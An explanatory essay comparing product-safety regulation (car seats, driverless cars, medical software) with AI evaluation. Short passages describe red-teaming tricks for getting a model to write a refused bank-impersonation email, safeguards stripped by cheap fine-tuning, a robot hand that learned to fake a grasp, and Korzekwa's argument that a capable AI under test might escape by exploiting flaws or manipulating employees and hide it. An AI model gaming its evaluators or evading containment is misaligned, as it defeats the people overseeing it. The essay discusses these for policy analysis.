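# Can international standards for AI evaluation work like product safety standards?

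## What product standards and AI evaluations are

A product standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out what a product must do, how to test it, or what the terms used to describe it mean. Governments rely on standards for products such as kettles, toys and child seats to keep dangerous goods out of shops. An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or tends to do, such as whether it answers medical questions correctly or helps a user who wants to defraud a pensioner. Governments, companies and standards bodies often propose testing AI systems to international standards, as cars and toys are tested. But a product safety system has many more parts than the standard itself.

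### From hazard to recall

For a child's car seat, the *hazard* is a crash. In the United States in 2020, 755 children aged 14 or under died as occupants of passenger vehicles, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a rule on child seats from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Of the 680 children whose restraint use was known, 286 were unrestrained. The agency estimates that in a passenger car, a child seat cuts the risk of death by 71 percent for babies under one and by 54 percent for children aged one to four. Figures like these let the agency measure harm without relying on laboratory tests.

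A regulator cannot test car seats by crashing real children, so it needs a *test method*, a procedure that simulates the hazard. Technicians strap the seat to a standardised bench that resembles the rear seat of a car, put a dummy in it, and suddenly change the speed of the whole assembly by 48 km/h (30 mph), about what happens in a severe frontal crash. The dummies represent children from newborn to ten years old, and all but the newborn carry instruments that measure the forces. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS No. 213 Child Restraint Systems* (2023) sets out the procedure for laboratories. Small details of the equipment matter. When one manufacturer, Graco, doubted that repeated tests on a new bench would give the same results, NHTSA specified stronger parts and tighter tolerances. Most seats on the market still passed on the new bench, but four models that their makers had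 certified on the old one failed because the dummy's head travelled too far.

A measurement becomes a verdict only when somebody adds a *pass mark*, the limit that separates a compliant product from a non-compliant one. The best known limit in NHTSA's *Child restraint systems* (2024), the text of the regulation, applies to the head injury criterion, or HIC:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}\le 1000$$

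Here *a* is the acceleration of the dummy's head in multiples of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, and the times are in seconds. The laboratory finds the worst stretch of the crash lasting no more than 36 milliseconds, averages the acceleration over it, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the length of the stretch. A steady 50 *g* for the full 36 milliseconds gives about 636, which passes, while a steady 60 *g* gives about 1,004, which fails. The chest's acceleration must not exceed 60 *g*, except in spikes that total no more than 3 milliseconds. The head must not travel forward more than 813 mm, or 720 mm when a strap also anchors the top of the seat. Adjustable parts must stay in the position they were in before the test.

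Pass marks are partly a matter of policy. NHTSA explains that it weighs each improvement to a child car seat against the seat's price, because fewer people may buy a more expensive seat, and the children who then ride without one could outnumber those the improvement would save.

The next step is *conformity assessment*, which means any procedure that shows a product meets the requirements, such as testing, inspection or certification. For American child seats, the manufacturer does this itself. It must take reasonable care, but it need not run the same test as the agency. Then it may *sell* the seat, with labels on correct use and a registration form that lets it write to the owner if the seat turns out to have a problem.

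The REO by Revolve360, a rotating car seat that the American company Evenflo had made since March 2025, did turn out to have a defect. NHTSA put one through the crash test with a dummy representing a three-year-old, as part of its yearly programme of *market surveillance*, meaning checks on products already on sale. The headrest slipped from a higher position to a lower one. NHTSA notified Evenflo on 15 June 2026. The company investigated, concluded on 12 July that the seat did not comply, and began a *recall* of 59,661 seats, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26C004* (2026). No parent could have spotted the fault, because it appears only in a dynamic test or a real crash. Consumer Reports' *Evenflo Recalls Nearly 60,000 REO by Revolve360 Car Seats for Injury Risk* adds that nobody had reported an injury and that a free repair kit was in development. The episode can count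 for the system, because a government test caught the defect before it was known to have hurt a child, or against it, because Evenflo had certified the seat itself and had been making it for more than a year.

### What the words mean

People use the word *standard* for both voluntary and legally binding documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, defines a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognised professional body usually approves and publishes. Companies follow a standard by choice unless a law makes it binding. A *technical regulation* is a product requirement that is legally binding from the start. The American rule on child car seats is officially called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213, but it is a technical regulation because nobody may legally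 sell a new seat that fails it.

It is also a *performance standard*, because it sets a result that the product must reach in a specified test. The maker is largely free to choose how to get the dummy's HIC below 1,000, whether with padding, a stiffer shell or a different harness. US law defines vehicle safety standards as minimum performance standards and requires the agency to state them in objective terms. A *process standard* instead sets how an organisation must operate, including how it keeps records, trains staff, manages risks and corrects mistakes. ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management, is a process standard. A factory can follow it and still make a seat that fails the sled test, because ISO 9001 sets no requirements for crash performance.

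### Three routes to market

In the United States, car and child seat makers bring their products to market by *self-certification*. The manufacturer declares that its product meets every applicable safety standard, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. NHTSA's handbook for new manufacturers, *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), states that the agency does not approve or certify products. According to an NHTSA legal interpretation, the agency does test vehicles and equipment from time to time.

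European cars need *type approval*, which means that an authority must approve a representative sample of a new model before the maker may sell it. The approval then covers other cars built to the same design. Specialist testing organisations, called technical services in European law, do the checking for the national authority. Approval used to rest mainly on tests of prototypes. According to VDA, the German car industry association, a later reform also requires member states to make regular spot checks on models already on the market.

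Manufacturers of many European consumer goods, including kettles and toys, use the *CE mark* to declare that their products meet EU requirements. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance states that no central EU body grants permission to use the mark, though shoppers often take it for official approval. The manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity and, according to the European Commission, is solely responsible for it. Some products with higher risks also need an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that may examine the design, the manufacturer's quality management, or a sample of the product along with the manufacturer's methods for making sure later units match it.

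### Two jobs for one document

The standards discussed so far are meant to keep people from harm, but many others are meant to make goods compatible, and so easier to trade. A screw from one factory fits a nut from another because both follow the same thread standard, and a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container packed in Shanghai because the container has standard dimensions and corner fittings. Meeting a compatibility standard does not show that a product is safe.

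One document may do both jobs, only one of them, or neither well. With child seats, compatibility directly serves safety. Parents often install seats wrongly, so NHTSA requires cars to have uniform anchor points in certain rear seating positions and child seats to have connectors that fit them. The anchor points are two bars where the cushion meets the backrest and an upper anchorage for a strap. The two aims can also conflict. When the agency invited comments on its new rule for child seats, the Chinese government replied that the American flammability requirement was too strict and should match international standards. Harmonisation would make the seats easier to export, but whether they would remain as resistant to fire depends on the international limit. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation from the secretariat of the World Trade Organization, describes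 the same tension in trade law, between removing unnecessary barriers and preserving each government's right to regulate.

The distinction matters for AI because a call for "international standards" can mean either. A shared format for reporting test results would help companies sell the same model in several countries, but it would not by itself make the model less likely to give dangerous advice.

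### How an AI evaluation works

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), a law-journal essay by two information scientists at the University of Michigan, describes evaluations as measurements of how a system performs on specified tasks, using specific metrics and data. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning. Others measure harms, such as how often a model produces stereotypes or flatters its user, or unwanted behaviour, such as repeating training data word for word.

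Most of the numbers that companies publish come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared. For example, a benchmark might ask, "A gardener plants 7 rows of 12 bulbs, and squirrels dig up 15. How many bulbs remain?" A program sends the question to the model, picks the final number out of the reply and compares it with the stored answer, 69. The model gets one point for a match and zero otherwise, even if its reasoning was sensible. If it gets 870 of 1,000 such questions right, its score is 87 percent. The people running the test also decide how to word the instructions, whether the model may use a calculator, and how many attempts it gets, and each choice can change the score. When the answer is an essay or advice, a person or a second AI model grades it against written criteria.

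The HIC and the benchmark score both reduce a complicated event to one number. The child seat's number is judged against a limit of 1,000, but the benchmark score of 87 percent has no set threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether it is good enough without knowing what the model is for. Using the passing mark from a human exam does not solve this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 got a passing score on the American bar exam, but the examiners set that mark for people who want to practise law, and, as Abdu and Jacobs point out, a lawyer's work is different from the exam.

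In *red teaming*, people or automated programs search for ways to make a system misbehave, without a fixed list of questions. If a model refuses to write an email that impersonates a bank, for example, a tester might ask for it as a sample for a staff training course, in another language, or one harmless-looking sentence at a time. The testers may report which tricks worked or what share of attempts succeeded. Red teaming can expose failures that no benchmark author thought of, but its results are harder to compare across systems. If testers find no failures, the model may be robust, or the testers may have lacked time or skill.

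### Who writes the standards and who runs the tests

Two committees matter most for formal AI standards, and both write documents rather than test models. The first is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish a large share of the world's industrial standards. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote. The second is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose job includes writing standards to support the EU's law on AI. That law already borrows from product regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the law sorts AI systems by risk, and that its high-risk class includes AI that serves as a safety component of a product, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

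In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the government's AI testing. It is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches how to test them. Academics, charities and companies write many of the benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". AI developers also design evaluations, run them on their own models, and use the results in both safety work and marketing.

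A car maker that certifies its own cars is in a similar position, except that it did not write the test. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this is because evaluations in other fields check a product against a standard that people have already deliberated over and agreed on. In AI, the evaluations came first, and policymakers now often speak of them as if they had the authority of standards.

In product safety too, someone has to develop a measurement before anyone can set a limit on it. When NHTSA added side-impact requirements for child seats in 2022, it first had to develop a new sled test, a new dummy and new injury criteria. That research led to a public rule with a fixed method, a fixed limit and a deadline for every maker to comply. AI benchmarks usually come into use without such a rule. Someone publishes a test, developers report scores on it, newer tests replace it, and there is still,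 in the words of Abdu and Jacobs, "little consensus about which evaluations are appropriate for which kinds of assessments". A developer can therefore choose the tests on which its model does well, whereas Evenflo's seat had to meet a legal requirement, already in force when NHTSA tested it, that the headrest stay in place.

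## What gets certified: driverless cars, medical devices and general-purpose models

A certificate covers a specific version of a product for its *intended use*, which is the use the maker states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. Evenflo, for example, certified one design of its rotating child seat for children of the heights and weights on the label. If the company changes the headrest latch, the old crash test no longer applies to the seats it sells. The certificate also doesn't cover the seat if a parent ties it to a bicycle trailer.

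Some AI already has to meet these conditions because it is part of a product that governments have regulated for decades. Driverless cars and medical software are the clearest examples. Both keep changing after approval, and regulators have managed this only by limiting them to narrow uses.

### Where a driverless car may drive

The developer of a driverless car must define its *operational design domain*, or operating domain, which is the car's equivalent of intended use. It specifies the areas, types of road, speeds, weather and hours in which the car may drive itself. A domain might include the surface streets of Phoenix at any hour but exclude freeways and snow. A person with a driving licence can drive almost anywhere because examiners trust people to carry their skills from one town to the next, but regulators do not trust software to do the same.

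A developer that wants a bigger domain must return to the regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, wanted to carry passengers in San Diego and Sacramento and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the larger domain in November 2025. In January 2026 Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees passenger services, to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, 2026). The commission approved it in August (CPUC, 2026).

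Self-certification covers the vehicle, but American states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. California rewrote its rules in April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The developer of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service. When public safety requires it, the DMV may also limit a company's fleet size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, which in effect changes their operating domain.

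A 50,000-mile test provides little evidence about how often a driverless car will injure people. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same crash rate would average 0.19 injury crashes over 50,000 miles and would have about an 83 percent chance of finishing the test with none.

California therefore also requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its domain. The developer might begin with a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. It then splits that into narrower claims (the car detects pedestrians at night, it stops in time on wet roads, it copes when a sensor fails) and supports each with test results, simulations or analysis. An assessor looks for missing claims and for evidence that does not support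 its claim. Waymo says that it judges every candidate software release against its own approval guidelines, and uses the safety case to check that this process is sound. In principle this solves the version problem, since each release gets its own decision. But assessing an argument takes more judgement than checking whether a crash-test dummy's head injury score is below 1,000, so two competent assessors can disagree.

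The first worldwide rules for driverless cars also rest on safety cases. A United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted them in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, validate the car in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules contain no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which was written about the January draft. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its car meets the standard.

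The forum adopted the rules twice because international vehicle regulation rests on two treaties with different members. UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That fits a UN working group official's forecast of January 2027, reported in an AFP story carried by CTV News. In October, NHTSA sent the group an outline with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Work zones had already caused Waymo serious trouble by then.

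### Waymo's record on streets and on freeways

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the full distance. It also estimates a 95 percent reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo takes the human figures from police reports and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report.

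The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's analysis found 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any city, and 84 percent fewer in Austin. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes, so both can be right. A regulator who wanted one number for how much safer the cars are would first have to decide which crashes to count.

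The 82 percent figure also doesn't apply to freeway driving, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets. After its cars entered construction zones in May, Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Its cars entered closed lanes in eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that road crews had marked off with cones, as Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

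On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the incidents in construction zones and a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, in which case its injury statistics could not have included them.

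Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which together seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished that software fix on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

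Waymo could use that stopgap because its cars have an operating domain, whereas Evenflo could not make its seat safe by restricting the roads it was used on. Waymo removed one kind of road from the intended use of every car it runs, and the fleet kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

The record is weaker evidence about any single version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. One release can be unsafe even when the average across releases is good. An update can also fail to fix the problem it was meant to solve. NHTSA is investigating whether software that Waymo installed in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights,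 since most of the violations came after the update. A fleet like this could hardly operate if every update cancelled its certificate, but a certificate that stayed valid through every update would soon cover software that nobody had assessed.

### Medical software with permission to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many kinds of diagnostic software before sale. The maker of a cleared device must normally file again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. That rule is manageable for a hip implant, but it can require a new application for each improvement to a program that could improve every time it is retrained on new scans. This gives makers a reason to leave the software as it was when it was cleared.

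In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker may make them without filing again. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a program flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it twice a year on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require a test on 2,000 scans the program has never seen, and allow release only if it catches at least 90 percent of the strokes and wrongly flags no more than 12 percent of healthy patients. The risk assessment would consider whether training on new scanners makes the program worse on old ones, and the maker would test for that separately. A version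 that meets the limits can go to hospitals, but one that also looks for tumours needs a new application because its intended use has changed.

Another rule keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A competitor that relies on the stroke program to show equivalence must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

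In the European Union, a notified body that has assessed the design of a high-risk medical device must also approve later changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system normally requires a new conformity assessment. The Act makes an exception similar to the American plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

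In both places the certificate can now cover a range of versions, with a test at the edge of the range. That works for the stroke program because its maker can predict what will change and everyone can agree what a missed stroke is. An essay in Lawfare proposes extending the approach to AI in general, with strict FDA-style review before sale and liability lawsuits afterwards. FDA review, however, starts from a claim that a product does a particular thing for particular patients. Under the EU's medical device regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare. A company that makes no medical claims for its chatbot can therefore stay outside the European device rules, even if many users ask it about chest pain.

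### A general-purpose model on the same terms

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can serve many uses its developer did not specify. The developer offers a model that can write, translate, program and answer questions, and customers decide what to do with it. Because the developer does not promise a specific use, such as flagging strokes or driving in Phoenix, the model's stated purpose is too broad for an assessor to test.

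Anton Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that splitting the model's uses into permitted and forbidden ones would not solve this, because its useful and harmful features draw on the same abilities. A model that can explain compound interest clearly to a student can use the same skill to help a swindler sell a fake investment. Leicht concludes that any rule has to trade benefits against harms. Product regulators already do this. NHTSA weighs the safety of child seats against their price, and the FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefit to patients is large enough. Leicht therefore goes too far in saying that product regulation offers no framework for such trades, but these agencies make them for one use at a time, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

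Versions are no easier to define. Developers replace their models often, and the same version can behave differently from one product to the next. A company that builds on a model writes standing instructions for it, which might make it a cheerful tutor or a terse legal assistant. The company may also connect the model to a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Once the model can make payments, a wrong answer that would otherwise only have misled a reader can send money to the wrong account.

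Customers can also *fine-tune* many models, which means training them further on their own examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A test of the original model would have been little guide to how the modified version, which kept the same name, responded to dangerous requests. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss modifications like Qi's, which use little computing power and change the model's responses a great deal.

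With general-purpose models, it is also unclear where the product ends. In an interview with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the policy researcher Bronwyn Howell observes that no single provider controls the whole chain, which can include open-source software at one end and other developers' applications at the other. A car maker also buys parts from hundreds of suppliers, but it puts its name on the finished car and is responsible for it, whereas the developer of a model may never learn what its customers have built. As a result, even well-executed evaluations of a model cannot by themselves prevent harm where people use it, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

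An FDA-style change control plan would not work for a general-purpose model as a whole, because its developer would have to state in advance how the next version will behave differently in every use and what score would be good enough in each. The maker of the stroke program can do that for one use, and a company that builds a product on top of the model sometimes can too.

### One model in a toy, a hiring tool and a coding agent

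Suppose three companies rent the same model from its developer. One puts it in a talking toy bear for children over three, another uses it to rank job applications, and the third turns it into a *coding agent*, a program that writes software, runs it and corrects its own mistakes.

The talking teddy bear is the easiest of these products to define. The toymaker controls the model's instructions, sells to a known group of users and can leave out web search and every other tool. Toy law already covers the bear's seams, small parts and battery compartment, and in the United States a laboratory accepted by the safety regulator must test them. These tests don't cover what the bear says. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested a bear called Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that it would discuss sex and explain where to find matches. The manufacturer withdrew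 Kumma, then put it back on sale with a newer model inside, though to shoppers it was the same bear. A certificate for the bear's conversation would mean something only if the toymaker kept the same version of the model or retested the bear after every change.

The hiring tool can also have a stated use, such as ranking applicants for warehouse jobs in Belgium by their experience. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and once those rules apply, the provider may generally assess the system itself and declare that it complies. Auditors can measure how often the tool selects people from different groups, and New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish audits that compare these rates. If the tool picks 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. American enforcement agencies have long treated anything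 below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city's law sets no minimum. But an employer who adds an instruction to prefer applicants without career gaps could lower the ratio for women without changing the model, so the certificate would have to limit which criteria employers may set.

The coding agent fails at an earlier step because "writing software" is too broad a purpose to certify. It covers a game for a school project, the controls of a water pump and a program that steals passwords. The same agent is fairly harmless in an empty folder and dangerous with access to a bank's servers. Its maker could define an operating domain, as is done for driverless cars, perhaps one folder with no internet connection and a person who approves each change. An assessor could then test whether the agent stays inside those limits. But people buy coding agents largely because they can work across a company's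 systems unattended, and few customers would want one limited enough to certify.

So the toy could be certified as a whole if its maker froze the model and somebody wrote a test for its conversation, and the hiring tool could be certified for one kind of job with fixed criteria. The coding agent could be certified only if it were so confined that it lost much of its use. Neither the toy's certificate nor the hiring tool's would cover the underlying model, because showing that a toy bear talks safely to four-year-olds does not show that the same model ranks warehouse workers fairly.

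### Harm before anything is sold

All of this assumes that the danger begins when the product reaches its users. Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the risks of advanced AI, disputed this in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He criticized the sequence in which a company develops an AI system, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. His example is a US Department of Defense diagram in which the formal evaluation comes only after the department has developed or bought the system.

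Korzekwa gives two reasons why this would fail for advanced AI. The first is that tests of a finished system may not show how it will behave in use. In one of his examples, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rating its attempts on video, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The second is that, even with a perfect final test, an AI system could do serious harm before anyone runs the test.

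Korzekwa argues that systems that are good at real tasks will learn to make and carry out plans, and that many plans go better with more access and influence. A capable system under test might therefore try to escape its test environment by exploiting a software flaw or manipulating an employee. The attempt could be hard to spot, because hiding it would help it succeed. The possible damage is also far greater than a faulty brake line could cause. Korzekwa writes about development and testing, but the reasoning also applies when a company uses an unreleased model for its own code and research. That model may have fewer restrictions than the public version and more access to the company's systems.

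His evidence shows that such things are possible, but not that they are likely. One example is a game-playing program that found a bug and collected nearly a million points, but the bug was inside the game. Another is the Morris worm, which infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day in 1988, but a person wrote and released it. The worm does show that software can spread without intelligence, so a system that got loose would not have to be brilliant to cause trouble.

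Governments regulate plenty of dangerous work before anything is sold. In the EU, operators of chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must have plans to prevent major accidents, whether or not their products are safe. American laboratories must register before they handle certain deadly germs, and drug companies need the FDA's permission before they try most new drugs on people. California's staged testing of driverless cars also protects the public from cars that have not yet carried a paying passenger. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that AI should borrow from aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and that treating AI as an outlier is "ahistorical".

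This reply refutes the broad claim that familiar safety regulation begins too late, but Korzekwa did not quite make that claim. He says he is no expert on product safety and that product-style rules may well be part of a good policy. His narrower point still holds, because certifying a finished product does not address risks in the months before its release. Similarly, testing the paint a chemical plant makes could not replace the rules for the plant that protect people nearby.

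AI law has only begun to draw this distinction. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under its preamble, a general-purpose model also does not count as placed on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. These requirements are closer to a chemical plant's accident plan than to a product certificate, and they include no equivalent of a crash test.

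The comparison with laboratories has its own weakness. A biosafety cabinet holds back a virus the same way every time, because a virus does not plan, and engineers can measure the airflow. A capable AI system might look for gaps in its containment, as Korzekwa feared, so a measure that worked on last year's model may need testing again on this year's. Inspectors of an AI laboratory would therefore face the version problem too, even before there was a product to certify.

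## How a test result predicts behaviour in use

A laboratory can't test a child seat in every possible crash. NHTSA's sled test uses one standard crash and a few sizes of dummy, while real crashes happen at many speeds and involve children of many builds. A pass is useful because engineers can infer from it how the seat will perform in other crashes.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that test results can predict how cars will behave in use, but not how today's AI will. They reason that anyone who approves a product before sale has to predict how it will perform in situations that no test covered. This requires a causal theory, an account of which factors produce the outcome and how. Engineers have such a theory for car crashes, but nobody has one for *deep learning*, the method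 behind nearly all current AI, in which a program adjusts up to billions of numbers until its outputs match patterns in its training data. People can inspect those numbers but cannot yet work out from them what the model will do with a new input. A benchmark score therefore describes how the model answered the benchmark's questions and does not guarantee how it will answer others. They conclude that a regulator who approves models on such scores will approve some dangerous ones.

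### From 56 km/h to 40 km/h

For a car, much of the theory is school physics. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h and should therefore withstand one at any lower speed. The same reasoning applies to a frontal crash test at 56 km/h. A car of mass *m* and speed *v* carries kinetic energy

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

and has to lose all of it while it stops, mostly by crumpling. For a car of 1,500 kg, that is about 181 kilojoules at 56 km/h and 93 kilojoules at 40 km/h. The mass cancels out of the comparison:

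$$\frac{E_{56}}{E_{40}}=\left(\frac{56}{40}\right)^2=1.96$$

A car crashing at 56 km/h has about twice the kinetic energy of the same car at 40 km/h. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, links how abruptly the car stops to the force on the people inside. A front end that keeps the passenger compartment intact at 56 km/h can also withstand a crash with less energy, so one test covers every slower crash of the same kind. At 80 km/h the car has about twice the energy it had in the test, and no engineer would treat the pass as evidence that the occupants would survive.

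AI benchmarks lack this backing. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that deep learning models often solve a benchmark without solving the task, because they exploit accidental patterns in the benchmark's data. For example, a chatbot toy that calls a parent whenever a child uses the word "help" would score 100 percent on a safety benchmark where every message from a child in danger contains that word and no harmless message does. At home, the toy would call a parent when a child says "help me find my red crayon" but go on chatting when another says "I ate the little round battery".

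Researchers call a rule like this a *shortcut*. A buyer can't use the score to tell this toy from one that recognises danger, because both score the same. A tester who suspects this particular shortcut can easily write messages that expose it, but the toy might have learned any of countless others, and the tester has to think of the right one. The crash engineer has an easier job because physics narrows down what can matter to factors such as speed, mass and stiffness, and rules out the colour of the paint.

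### What a thousand clean answers establish

Testers who lack a theory can still count failures. Suppose that a model gives a bad answer with some fixed probability *p*, and that a tester tries 1,000 prompts and gets no bad answers. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, the tester sets that chance to 5 percent:

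$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, we can estimate that it fails on at most about 0.3 percent of prompts (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). Over 10 million uses, it could still fail up to 30,000 times. To lower that limit to ten, the tester would need about 3 million answers without a failure. For the same reason, California's 50,000-mile trials are weak evidence about how often a driverless car injures people.

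The bound also holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are all in English, 5 percent of real use is in Norwegian, and the model fails on a tenth of the Norwegian prompts. Those failures alone would come to 50,000 in 10 million uses, well above the supposed maximum, and a longer English test would not find any of them. Malicious users cause still more failures, because they search for the prompts that fail and share them.

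Even if the benchmark were built from real conversations, Stanovsky and colleagues argue, developers would modify their models until they passed, and in doing so fit them to the benchmark's quirks. A model can also pass by luck if its developer tries enough versions. A model that fails on 0.3 percent of prompts has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, each on fresh prompts, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The tester would need to know about the other 19 attempts to interpret that result.

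*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistics, treats it as proven that certificates based on benchmarks can pass unsafe systems. They can, as can any test on a sample. A regulator needs to know how often this happens. For some ordinary products it has been rare, even though their tests involve very little theory. Other products have failed unexpectedly even though the theory behind their tests was good.

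### Airbags in slow crashes

In the 1990s, American cars had to protect both belted and unbelted dummies in crashes into a rigid barrier at up to 48 km/h (30 mph). According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), the rule was a performance standard and left the airbag's design open. Because a slower crash involves less energy, a car that passed should have been even safer at lower speeds.

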